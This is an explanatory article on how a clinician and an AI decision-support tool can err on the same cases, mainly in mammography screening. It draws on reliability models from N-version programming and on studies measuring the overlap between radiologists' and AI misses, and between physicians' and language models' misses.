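# Reliability of Clinicians Using AI Decision Support When Their Errors Are Correlated

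## Background: a clinician and a machine judging the same case

Clinical decision support is software that analyses a patient's data and gives a clinician a mark, a score or a suggestion, but the clinician makes the final decision. Both can be wrong, and whether the two together are safer than the clinician alone depends largely on how often they make mistakes on the same patients. Most of the evidence on this question comes from breast screening, because commercial aids for reading breast X-rays have been available since 1998.

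In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman with no symptoms has a mammogram in Germany's national screening programme, consisting of four X-ray images, two of each breast. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure at sites that use one commercial AI system. The software tags an examination "normal" if it rates it highly unsuspicious, but this woman's examination gets no such tag. A radiologist looks at the images, sees nothing suspicious and is about to report them as clear. An alert then appears, with a small area of the left breast outlined, because the software has rated the examination highly suspicious. The radiologist looks again and has to accept or reject the suggestion.

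A second radiologist reads the same images independently. If either of them finds the case suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist, and if it still seems suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging. Otherwise she is told that the screening found no problem. However many people and programs take part, the result is a single decision to recall her or not.

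Radiologists call the person who interprets the images the reader, while engineers who study people working with machines usually say operator. The aid is the automated component that marks, scores or recommends, whatever its design.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

The programme can fail to recall a woman with cancer (a false negative) or recall a healthy woman (a false positive). The table shows invented but realistic counts for 10,000 women.

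| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Not recalled | 20 | 9,580 | 9,600 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

The top row is close to German practice, where Eisemann and colleagues counted 41.9 recalls and 6.2 detected cancers per 1,000 women. The 20 missed cancers are harder to check, because nobody knows at screening that a cancer has been missed. Doctors diagnose some of them later, between screening rounds, as interval cancers. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women for ordinary reading by two radiologists.

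Sensitivity is the share of cancers that lead to a recall, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy women who are not recalled, here 9,580 of 9,920, or about 96.6%. Prevalence is the share of women who have cancer, here 0.8%. With prevalence this low, the percentage of correct decisions means very little, because a reader who recalled nobody would be right about 9,920 women in 10,000 and would miss every cancer.

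There is a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. A reader who recalls women on slighter suspicion will find more cancers but also recall more healthy women, and the same is true of an algorithm tuned to mark more. Prevalence also matters because readers may behave differently when one case in three is a cancer than when fewer than one in a hundred is. Researchers testing an aid usually assemble a set of cases with far more cancers than a screening clinic sees, because the test would otherwise take too long.

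### Kinds of aid

The oldest kind of decision support, computer-aided detection, only marks places on an image. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Computer Aided Detection*. The reader interprets the mammogram unaided, then switches on the tool and looks at a copy of the images with marks, known as prompts, on the features that deserve attention. The reader checks for any marked features missed the first time and revises the first assessment if necessary.

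The tools' designers divided the reader's task into detection, which means noticing a feature, and classification, which means deciding whether the feature is probably cancer. They meant the prompts to help only with detection, by making up for lapses of attention. Manufacturers told users not to treat the tools as a source of diagnoses, and one product reinforced this by displaying its prompts only on low-resolution copies. The tools also placed many prompts on harmless features, because the designers accepted false alarms in order to miss few cancers.

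In guidance dated September 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates these detection aids from two other kinds of device. Besides directing attention, a computer-assisted diagnostic device gives the likelihood of disease, specifies its type, severity or stage, or recommends an intervention. The FDA's example is a program that marks nodules on a lung scan and gives the probability that each one is malignant. A triage device reduces or removes some part of the care that a clinician now provides, for instance by declaring certain scans normal so that no clinician needs to read them.

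Current AI for mammography mixes these functions. Typical products outline a suspicious area and attach a score, which DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables* describes as the relative confidence of cancer at a given site. A programme may show this score to the reader during reading, use it to sort examinations before anyone reads them, or count it as an additional reader's opinion. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, in *ESR Essentials*) treat all such tools as optional help whose findings the radiologist may always overrule.

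A score can be judged right or wrong only after someone chooses a cut-off, the value at which it counts as an alarm. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes one product that worked as an independent reader with a cut-off fixed in advance at 53.4, and another whose scores were shown to radiologists in low, medium and high bands, with no cut-off. To count the errors of an aid like the second, an evaluator has to choose a cut-off, and the count will depend on that choice.

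Triage changes the situation more than the other uses do because it can remove the clinician from some cases. Radiologists still read the examinations that the German software tags as "normal", so they can catch a cancer it missed. Where a programme lets the software close such cases alone, no radiologist can catch its misses, and there is no clinician-software pair whose reliability could be studied.

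The newest aids are language models, which propose diagnoses from a doctor's written description of the patient. General practice trainees in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, typically worked out their own ideas first and then asked a model what they had overlooked, or used it as a second opinion. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, recent systems are moving from single answers towards support throughout a consultation. Schiaffino and colleagues knew of no clinical applications of language models in breast imaging in August 2025. A list of possible diagnoses is harder to mark right or wrong than a recall decision, because an evaluator has to decide, for example, whether listing the correct disease fourth counts as a success.

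### One system with two parts

Medical researchers usually test an aid by comparing results with and without it, and do not model how those results arise. Reliability engineers, by contrast, use the ways a system's parts fail to predict how often the whole system will fail. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this approach to mammography. They treated the aid and the reader as two components of one system that turns a mammogram into a decision. Such a model is attractive because it can be applied to conditions that no trial has covered, such as a clinic with a different mix of cases or an aid with an improved algorithm.

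In this vocabulary, "failure" means any wrong output, whatever the cause, and implies no blame. An aid that overlooks a tumour has failed, whether because of a programming error or the limits of pattern matching. A reader who does not recall a woman with cancer for further tests has failed, even if the images were misleading and no colleague would have done better. Because the reader's decision is also the system's output, the system fails whenever the reader does, but not necessarily when the aid does.

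A system has redundancy when more than one component can do the same job, so that it survives the loss of one. An airliner with two engines, for example, can land on one. A reader and an aid are redundant, at least for noticing suspicious features, and Strigini and colleagues distinguish two possible benefits. The first comes from repetition, because if lapses of attention are random, a second look will catch some of what the first missed. The second comes from diversity. Every reader and every algorithm is more likely to err on some cases than on others, and an aid that tends to err on different cases from the reader can help with those the reader is likely to get wrong, even if it is much worse than the reader on most other cancers.

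The table helps show how much this matters. Suppose its 20 missed cancers are those a reader working alone would miss, and an aid tested by itself also misses 20 of the 80 cancers. If both miss the same 20, the aid marks none of the cancers the reader overlooked, so it offers no protection against missing them. If the aid's 20 misses are all among the 60 cancers the reader finds, it marks every cancer the reader overlooked.

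Independent errors lie between these extremes. Two parties err independently when knowing that one failed on a case does not change the probability that the other failed. An aid that misses a quarter of all cancers would then miss 5 of the 20 that the reader misses and mark the other 15. The aid's sensitivity is 75% in all these situations, so a hospital that knows only that figure cannot tell how many of the reader's misses the aid would mark.

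A mark on a cancer helps the patient only if the reader acts on it. The reader may look at the marked area and dismiss it, missing a cancer that the aid detected. For healthy women, a false mark does harm only if the reader does not dismiss it.

An analyst who assumes that the clinician's and the machine's errors are independent can combine their separately measured error rates without studying both on the same cases. Strigini and colleagues did not expect this assumption to hold for mammography, and there are two different reasons to doubt it.

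### Two causes of coinciding errors

Some cases are hard for both clinicians and software. For example, a small cancer may leave only a faint trace on an X-ray, barely distinguishable from the tissue around it. A radiologist may overlook it and the software may give the images a low score, even though neither result influenced the other, because the images contain too little information. This problem, called shared difficulty, produces coinciding errors even when the two work separately, and telling the radiologist to be more sceptical of the software will not remove it.

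Influence works through the reader's knowledge of the aid's output. For example, another woman's mammogram shows an ambiguous shadow. The reader notices it and, working alone, would recall her. But the aid has not marked the shadow, which reassures the reader, who decides not to recall her. The shadow turns out to be cancer, and the aid's error has caused the reader's.

The aid's influence can also be good, since its purpose is to correct the reader. Alberdi and colleagues quote a reader who said of one case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", and who then decided that a recall was probably right. But that reader was using the prompt to classify a feature as well as to find it, which the tool's designers had not intended.

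The harmful side of influence is called automation bias, a term from aviation. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, says the industry automated flight systems because so many accidents were traced to human error, and argues that the new aids created different opportunities for error. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly prepared scenarios in airline-style "glass cockpits", where electronic displays replace dials. They used the term for errors made when automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Alberdi and colleagues give a definition that is easier to test, in which an operator makes more errors with the aid than on the same task without it. Both definitions describe people who follow an aid's output over other evidence.

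Such errors take two forms. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the aid did not signal it, as happened with the ambiguous shadow. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong signal, for example by recalling a healthy woman because the aid marked a harmless feature.

Some of this reliance on the aid is reasonable rather than careless. If an aid marks most cancers and also marks many healthy breasts, the absence of any prompt is evidence that a woman is healthy, and it deserves some weight. Readers go wrong when they give it too much. In Skitka's laboratory tasks, participants could check the aid against gauges they knew to be accurate. A reader has only the images, and will rely on the aid most where the images are hardest to interpret.

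Readers also cannot easily guard against an influence they do not notice. One of the German trainees in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said of language models, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded". That is a sound rule, but Alberdi and colleagues point out that a similar warning on the label of a mammography aid can help only users who are aware of how they use the prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns that fluent, assured prose may convey more confidence than a model's answer deserves, though it found no studies that had tested this directly.

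Shared difficulty and influence call for different remedies. A developer can reduce shared difficulty by building an aid that does well on the cancers readers tend to miss. Influence depends more on how and when the reader sees the output. With either one, a hospital's records will show that readers miss more cancers where the aid placed no mark. Readers may have missed those cancers because they were faint, or because they took the missing mark as a reason not to recall the patient. Nobody can tell which without finding out how readers judge the same cases with the aid switched off.

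## How shared case difficulty makes errors coincide

Shared difficulty is easiest to study when readers finish searching the images before they see the aid's marks, because the aid then cannot influence their search. The designers of the older detection aids wanted readers to work in this order. Strigini and colleagues began by modeling this procedure, which they called "parallel detection".

### The parallel detection model

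In this model, the aid helps only with detection, as its designers intended. If either the reader or the aid detects the feature that indicates cancer, the reader examines it, ideally with the same care in either case. The reader then classifies it alone, so nothing corrects a classification mistake.

A cancer can therefore go unrecalled in two ways. The reader and the aid may both overlook it, or at least one of them may notice it and the reader may then dismiss it as harmless. For a randomly chosen woman with cancer, this gives

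miss rate = J + (1 − J) × C

where J is the probability that both parties overlook the cancer, and C is the probability that the reader dismisses a cancer that one of them has noticed. If C is 10%, even an aid that never overlooked anything would leave 10% of cancers unrecalled.

J is harder to obtain. Suppose a hospital's readers overlook 10.5% of cancers and the aid, tested alone, also overlooks 10.5%. Multiplying these gives 1.1%, but that is correct only if the errors are independent. Strigini and colleagues point out that working separately guarantees only a weaker property, conditional independence. For any one mammogram, the aid's success or failure does not change the reader's chance of noticing the cancer. That chance still varies between mammograms, and so does the aid's.

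### From varying difficulty to joint misses

Suppose that 90% of cancers are easy to detect and 10% are hard, and that the same cancers are hard for both the reader and the aid.

| Cancers | Share of all cancers | Reader overlooks | Aid overlooks | Both overlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard | 10% | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| All | 100% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 3.8% |

Multiplying is valid within each row because all the cancers in a row are equally difficult. Weighting each row's result by how common that kind of cancer is gives 0.9 × 0.25% + 0.1 × 36%, or 3.8%, which is more than three times the 1.1% that the hospital would have calculated from the overall rates.

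Suppose 100 of 1,000 cancers are hard. The reader misses 105 of the 1,000, and 60 of those are hard. A cancer the reader misses is therefore probably a hard one, and the aid is likely to miss hard cancers too. The aid marks about 67 of the reader's 105 misses, but it would mark 94 if its errors were independent of the reader's.

The same reasoning works for any number of classes. Let h(x) be the reader's chance of overlooking a cancer of class x, and m(x) the aid's. Both overlook it with probability h(x) × m(x), and J is the average of that product over all cancers. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

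J = (reader's average rate) × (aid's average rate) + covariance of h(x) and m(x)

In the example, the covariance is 2.7 percentage points, the difference between 3.8% and 1.1%. Covariance is positive when cancers that are hard for the reader also tend to be hard for the aid, and zero when a cancer's difficulty for one is unrelated to its difficulty for the other or when all cancers are equally hard for at least one of them.

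With C at 10%, the reader alone would miss 19.5% of cancers. Adding the aid lowers this to 13.4%, according to the miss-rate formula with the covariance included in J. Calculating J as if the errors were independent would give 11.0%, which is 2.4 percentage points too low.

The answer also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the cases. Suppose each party overlooks 90% of the harder half of the hard cancers and 30% of the rest. Each still overlooks 60% of hard cancers on average, but the share that both overlook rises from 36% to 45%, and J rises from 3.8% to 4.7%. An analyst who uses a few broad classes and multiplies within each will probably underestimate the overlap, because cases within a class still vary in how difficult they are for both parties.

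### Evidence from software

Strigini and colleagues took this formula from research on software, where engineers had hoped to get independent failures through N-version programming. In this method, several programmers write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system adopts the majority's output. Its advocates calculated the benefit by assuming that programmers who do not communicate make unrelated mistakes.

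In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Knight and Leveson accepted 27 programs that had each passed 200 trial cases, ran them all on a million random inputs, and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

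The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at the same rates. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

The students had made some of the same mistakes, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault turned up at both universities. Four programs, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. Their alternative explanation was that debugging and testing remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

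Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out how varying difficulty could have this effect. They defined θ for each input as the proportion of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on it. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, θ² equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. This is the covariance formula for two parties who find the same things hard, as in the example with easy and hard cancers. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so on average, programs written separately fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

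Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the condition is picked at random before both coins are tossed, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails on 26% of tosses instead of 25%. The results are correlated because the same condition applies to both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

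They also warn that errors can be rare without being independent. In one of their hypothetical populations, the average program fails on only 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five such programs cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, but would cut it more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently.

A trained human reader and an aid that runs a pattern-matching algorithm differ much more than two programmers do. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance. A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, in which case the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

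In the cancer example, suppose instead that the reader overlooks 60% of one tenth of cancers, the aid overlooks 60% of a different tenth, and each overlooks 5% of the other cancers. Each still overlooks 10.5% of cancers overall, but the two miss the same cancer in only 0.8% of cases, less than the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

An analysis should not assume, without measurement, that cases that are hard for one member of a pair tend to be easier for the other (a negative covariance). Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify that assumption in a real application. The one negative result they cite came from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they call rather contrived. They were more confident that the cases that are hard would always differ somewhat between two methods, so a mixed pair should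 be more reliable than a pair built by the same method if the individual failure rates are equal. If one member of the mixed pair is much less reliable, however, its errors may outweigh the benefit of the difference.

Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the 1986 experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers and got a similar result. At least two of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

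Both experiments also showed that redundancy can help even when failures are not independent. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three of the 1986 programs were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. In the 2026 experiment, majority voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But at least one trio in twenty failed on 419 inputs, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that two members share.

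Some recent evidence also supports combining different methods. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs written by twelve language models on 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, but less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

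These experiments make it unreasonable to assume that two parties' errors have zero covariance merely because the parties work separately. They cannot supply the covariance for mammography, which researchers have to measure directly on readers and aids.

### How much safety does a weak aid add?

Researchers often express overlap as a correlation coefficient, φ, instead of a joint failure rate. Ron and colleagues, for example, use it to compare pairs of programs. A value of 1 means that two parties fail on exactly the same cases, and 0 means that they fail together as often as independent parties would. If one party fails on a share p of cases and the other on a share q, the conversion is

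J = p × q + φ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

In the example with easy and hard cancers, φ is 0.29. The conversion is valid whatever makes the errors coincide, so a correlation coefficient alone cannot distinguish shared difficulty from influence.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes an optimistic argument about laboratory safety. Researchers who built a benchmark had judged current AI models unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour objects that it is wrong to judge the AI as if it worked alone, because people miss hazards too, and a hazard goes undetected only when both the person and the AI miss it. By this reasoning, a person who misses 20% of hazards and an AI that misses 30% would together miss only 6%.

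That 6% is 20% multiplied by 30%, so it is correct only if the two parties' misses are independent. The table below gives Radpour's three scenarios and adds two columns calculated from the conversion formula. Complete overlap means that the party with more misses also misses every hazard the other misses.

| Person misses | AI misses | Both miss if independent (Radpour) | Both miss if φ = 0.3 | Both miss if overlap is complete |
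|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 13.9% | 20% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 50% (tired, on a night shift) | 30% | 15% | 21.9% | 30% |

In the middle row, a correlation of 0.3 almost doubles the joint misses, from 6% to 11.5%. The AI then prevents 8.5 misses per 100 hazards instead of the 14 that Radpour calculates. With complete overlap it prevents none, because the 30% of hazards it misses include all those the person misses. The correlation of 0.3 is illustrative, not measured, but in the example with easy and hard cancers, having one case in ten that was hard for both was enough to produce nearly the same value.

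Shared difficulty can make errors coincide even if the person never defers to the AI. Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous regime and wants benchmarks to measure them, but the paper's example of how they arise is people deferring uncritically to wrong output. Radpour overlooks shared difficulty in expecting the errors of an AI that serves only as an adviser or an auditor to remain largely uncorrelated with lapses of human attention.

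Still, the argument is strong when people miss things because they are tired or distracted. Software does not get tired, so there is no obvious reason for its errors to fall on the cases a radiologist reads at the end of a long shift. The night-shift row also shows a benefit that does not require their errors to be independent. The tired person misses 50% of hazards and the AI misses 30%, so even with complete overlap, of every 100 hazards the AI catches 20 that the person misses. An aid that misses fewer hazards than its user always catches some that the user misses, though the user still has to act on them.

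Fatigue could change how much the same AI helps. Suppose an alert person misses 200 of 1,000 hazards, and the person's and the AI's errors have a correlation of 0.3. The AI then catches 85 of those 200 (43%). If fatigue makes the person miss another 300, scattered at random among the hazards an alert person would have noticed, the AI catches about 231 of them (77%). If fatigue instead made people miss the faintest hazards first, the AI would catch fewer.

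Some evidence suggests that lapses can be random in this sense. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, had students look for a letter T among many Ls and showed them every display twice. If misses were random, the share of targets missed both times would be the product of the two miss rates, as under independence in the table. If misses were due to the display, the share would equal the smaller of the two rates, as under complete overlap. The observed share almost matched the product, so the students' misses were nearly all random.

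However, those letters were clearly visible on a plain grey background, and Li and colleagues note that targets in mammography are often less clear. They also report that perhaps 70% of the lesions missed on mammograms are visible when someone points to them afterwards. Many of these misses could therefore be lapses of attention, although a lesion that is visible in hindsight may still be one that most readers would overlook.

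Radpour also treats false alarms as a minor problem compared with missed hazards. That may be fair in a laboratory, but it is harder to accept in breast screening, where healthy women outnumber women with cancer by more than a hundred to one and each false recall leads to further tests.

### Why readers may not fit the model

The parallel detection model would be convenient if analysts could measure each part separately. There is plenty of data on unaided readers, and a developer can test the aid by itself. Strigini and colleagues doubted that these figures would remain valid when readers used the aid, because the aid might change how well readers detect features, how they classify them, or both.

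The division between detection and classification is also uncertain. A reader may not do them as separate steps, and Strigini and colleagues did not know how to identify what passes from one to the other. When a reader fails to recall a woman with cancer, the record of that decision does not show whether the reader overlooked the tumour or saw it and dismissed it.

How much an aid can help depends on whether readers overlook cancers or notice and dismiss them. Suppose two readers each miss 20% of cancers when working alone. The first overlooks 18% and dismisses 2%, while the second overlooks 2% and dismisses 18%. An aid that detected every cancer would reduce the first reader's misses to about 2%, but the second reader's only to about 18%.

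Eye tracking partly addresses this problem. Li and colleagues describe a widely used scheme that classifies misses by where the reader looked. In a search error, the reader's eyes never come near the tumour. In a recognition error, they land on or near it but move on with no sign that the reader noticed it. In a decision error, the reader looks at it for a considerable time but misjudges it. Search and recognition errors correspond roughly to failures of detection, and decision errors to failures of classification. But the boundary between the two depends on how long the eyes rest on a place, which is only an indirect sign of what the reader noticed.

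Even if the two steps were separable, readers might not follow the intended procedure. They may take a feature less seriously because only the aid detected it, or more seriously because both did. Examining the images and prompts together is quicker than searching first and checking afterwards, and Strigini and colleagues observed that there may be nothing in a clinic or a trial to stop readers doing this, perhaps without realising it. A reader's chance of missing a cancer on a given mammogram would then depend on whether the aid had marked it, so conditional independence would no longer hold and the covariance of difficulty would not account for all the joint misses. Strigini and colleagues therefore turned to a model in which the aid's output can affect everything the reader does.

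## Measured overlap between clinicians' and machines' errors

To measure how often a clinician and an aid fail together, researchers must know the correct answers and have each assess the same cases without access to the other's answers. Breast screening programmes keep old mammograms, so researchers can run software on images that radiologists read years earlier and compare both sets of results with the women's later outcomes. Few such studies report a joint failure rate, but several give enough figures to calculate one.

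### Old mammograms with known outcomes

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography software on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five UK screening services. Radiologists had read the mammograms in 2015 and 2016. The researchers counted the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, which included the next routine screen three years later. The counts below are calculated from the totals and percentages in the paper.

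| When doctors diagnosed the cancer | Cancers | AI flagged | AI did not flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 876 | 800 | 76 |
| Between screens (interval cancers) | 336 | 84 | 252 |
| At the next screen | 789 | 198 | 591 |
| Total | 2,001 | 1,082 | 919 |

The screening services did not diagnose 1,125 of these cancers at the original screen (56%), and the AI did not flag 919 (46%). Both failed on 843 (42%), whereas 26% would be expected if their errors were independent. The AI flagged 91% of the cancers that the radiologists had found but only 25% of the others.

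The same pattern appears in Norway. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports that the 10% of examinations with the highest AI scores included 93% of the cancers found at screening but 38% of interval cancers.

A smaller Spanish study found almost complete overlap between the cancers missed by radiologists and those missed by AI. The systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) summarises its results for about 16,000 examinations with two years of follow-up. Radiologists missed 15 of 113 cancers. The AI missed 13, all of which the radiologists had also missed. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed about two of the same cancers.

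These figures exaggerate the overlap, however, because they include some later cancers that were invisible at the original screen or had not yet begun to grow. Missing those cancers was not an error by either the radiologist or the program, so a fair estimate has to separate them from the ones that somebody could have found.

### Interval cancers that were visible in hindsight

Radiologists can attempt this separation by reviewing the earlier images. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues collected the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had interval cancers. Three radiologists reviewed them mixed with 90 normal mammograms, so they could not assume every woman had cancer. The radiologists judged that 37 of the 119 showed signs that called for further tests and 82 did not.

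The software scored each examination from 0 to 100. It gave 50 or more to 51% of the examinations with visible signs and to 13% of those without. It also gave 50 or more to 13% of women without cancer, so the scores are weak evidence that it had detected anything in the images without visible signs. Subelack and colleagues nonetheless take them as a hint that AI can detect some cancers that radiologists cannot see.

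Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, also checked whether the AI had marked the right place. They studied 46 interval cancers in women screened in Norway with tomosynthesis, a kind of mammography that produces images of thin layers of the breast. The reviewing radiologists knew where each cancer had been found. In 27 cases they saw something at that site, although often not enough to justify a recall. In the other 19 they saw nothing that justified one. The AI marked the right place in 15 of the 27 cases but only one of the 19.

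It had nevertheless given seven of those 19 examinations an intermediate or high score, so six of its seven marks were in the wrong place. A study that counted scores without checking locations would record all seven cancers as found by the AI. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* shows the same problem in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The tool gave intermediate or elevated scores to 10 of 18 examinations that preceded interval cancers, but marked the cancer in three.

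These reviews are good evidence that the limits of the image cause some of the overlap. Where experts see no sign of a tumour even in hindsight, software mostly fails too. There may be exceptions. Moshina and colleagues cite earlier work on ordinary mammograms in which an older version of the same AI correctly marked 37 cancers that reviewers had classed as invisible.

The Swiss and UK figures can be combined to roughly estimate the overlap on visible cancers. The AI flagged 25% of interval cancers in both studies. The estimate assumes that 31% of the UK interval cancers were visible, as in Switzerland, and that the AI flagged 51% of those. If invisible cancers and those found at the next screen are excluded, the radiologists would have missed about 11% of cancers, the AI 13%, and both 5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed only 1.4%. The estimate depends heavily on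 which cancers reviewers call visible. In *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*, a UK study, reviewers classed only 13% of interval cancers as missed.

Even flagging the right area would have added little in some cases. Of the 37 Swiss cancers with visible signs, the original radiologists had already discussed 23 at a consensus meeting, and had sent 15 of those women for further tests that did not find the cancer.

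### Cancers that only one party misses

Despite the overlap, software finds many cancers that radiologists miss. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second of two radiologists with the AI. The radiologist and AI together detected 231 cancers that the two radiologists had missed, but missed 40 that the two radiologists had detected.

van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, examined what such cancers look like. They started with 1,829 examinations from six European institutions, which radiologists had read without AI in earlier experiments. Tissue analysis or at least a year of follow-up had established who had cancer. The researchers then selected cancers on which a commercial AI and at least one radiologist disagreed. After exclusions they had 15 that the AI had missed and 11 that a radiologist had missed.

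The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that radiologists missed. Fourteen other radiologists then looked at all 26 cancers. They gave a rating of "very likely" malignant 32% of the time for cancers that their colleagues had missed, and 20% of the time for those that the AI had missed. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that radiologists more often overlooked a cancer, while the AI more often scored one too low.

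The sample is small, and 10 of the 11 cancers that radiologists missed came from one dataset. It also excludes by design every cancer that both the radiologists and the AI missed, so it cannot provide a joint failure rate.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in the size of missed cancers. Five radiologists and an AI separately read mammograms from 220 women, with pathology and two years of follow-up as the reference standard. The eight cancers listed as missed by the AI averaged 10 mm, while the 15 missed by at least one radiologist averaged 16 mm, about the same as all 95 cancers in the study. If radiologists' misses are no smaller than other cancers, lapses of attention may explain many of them. The paper does not report how many cancers were missed by both the AI and at least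 one radiologist.

*AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence of shared difficulty, but that evidence is hard to interpret. The study covered 729 biopsy-proven cancers from Australian screening, all in women whose earlier examination two radiologists had reported as normal. Expert reviewers compared the earlier and later images and judged that the radiologists had missed 188 cancers that were visible in the earlier images. The better of two AI models failed on 32 of those 188 (17%) and on about 10% of the other cancers.

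If the AI had read the same images as the radiologists, this would give a joint failure rate of 4.4%, compared with about 3.1% for independent errors. Jiang and colleagues do not make clear which examination the AI read, but it probably had the later images, because it detected almost 90% of the cancers that experts could not see on the earlier ones even in hindsight. Their conclusion that AI could find over 82% of the cancers that two radiologists miss therefore needs a test on the earlier images.

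The results show that some cancers are harder for both clinicians and machines. The better model detected 95.5% of cancers when two experts' outlines of the tumour matched almost exactly, compared with 90.8% when their outlines matched poorly.

### Physicians and language models on written cases

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on language models. It uses 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. Each case describes a patient's symptoms, history and test results. Each case's author set the correct diagnosis in advance, and an editorial board checked it. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list, and the researchers asked each of five language models for its five most probable diagnoses. In the table, a miss means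 the correct diagnosis is not in the top five. The joint rates are calculated from the ranges in the paper.

| Pair | Physicians miss | Model misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One physician and the best model | 49% | 34% | 24% | 17% |
| One physician and the weakest model | 49% | 54% | 34% | 26% |
| Five physicians' combined list and the best model | 22% | 34% | 15% | 7% |
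| Five physicians' combined list and the weakest model | 22% | 54% | 18% | 12% |

The correlation between one physician's errors and one model's errors is about 0.3. It is nearly 0.4 between the best model and a group of five physicians whose answers are combined. Combining the physicians' answers corrects many individual mistakes, so the cases the group still misses are more often hard for everyone, including the model.

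A physician and a model that both miss a diagnosis may still give different wrong answers, which cannot happen when the only choice is whether to recall a woman for further tests. Zöller and colleagues found that physicians and models agreed on their first-choice diagnosis less often when both were wrong than they did overall. Such disagreement can prompt the physician to think again, even when neither answer is right.

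The joint rates may not carry over to a clinic, because the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine and very rare ones. The scoring method could also create some overlap. A computer matched each answer to a code in a medical dictionary, so if the official answer was unusually specific, the physician and the model could both lose credit for a reasonable but broader answer.

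The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much stronger. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the model's miss rate, so it should fall as models improve, but the correlation may not, because the cases a stronger model still misses may be the ones physicians find hardest. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) say they know of no hospital that has published such a comparison on its own patients.

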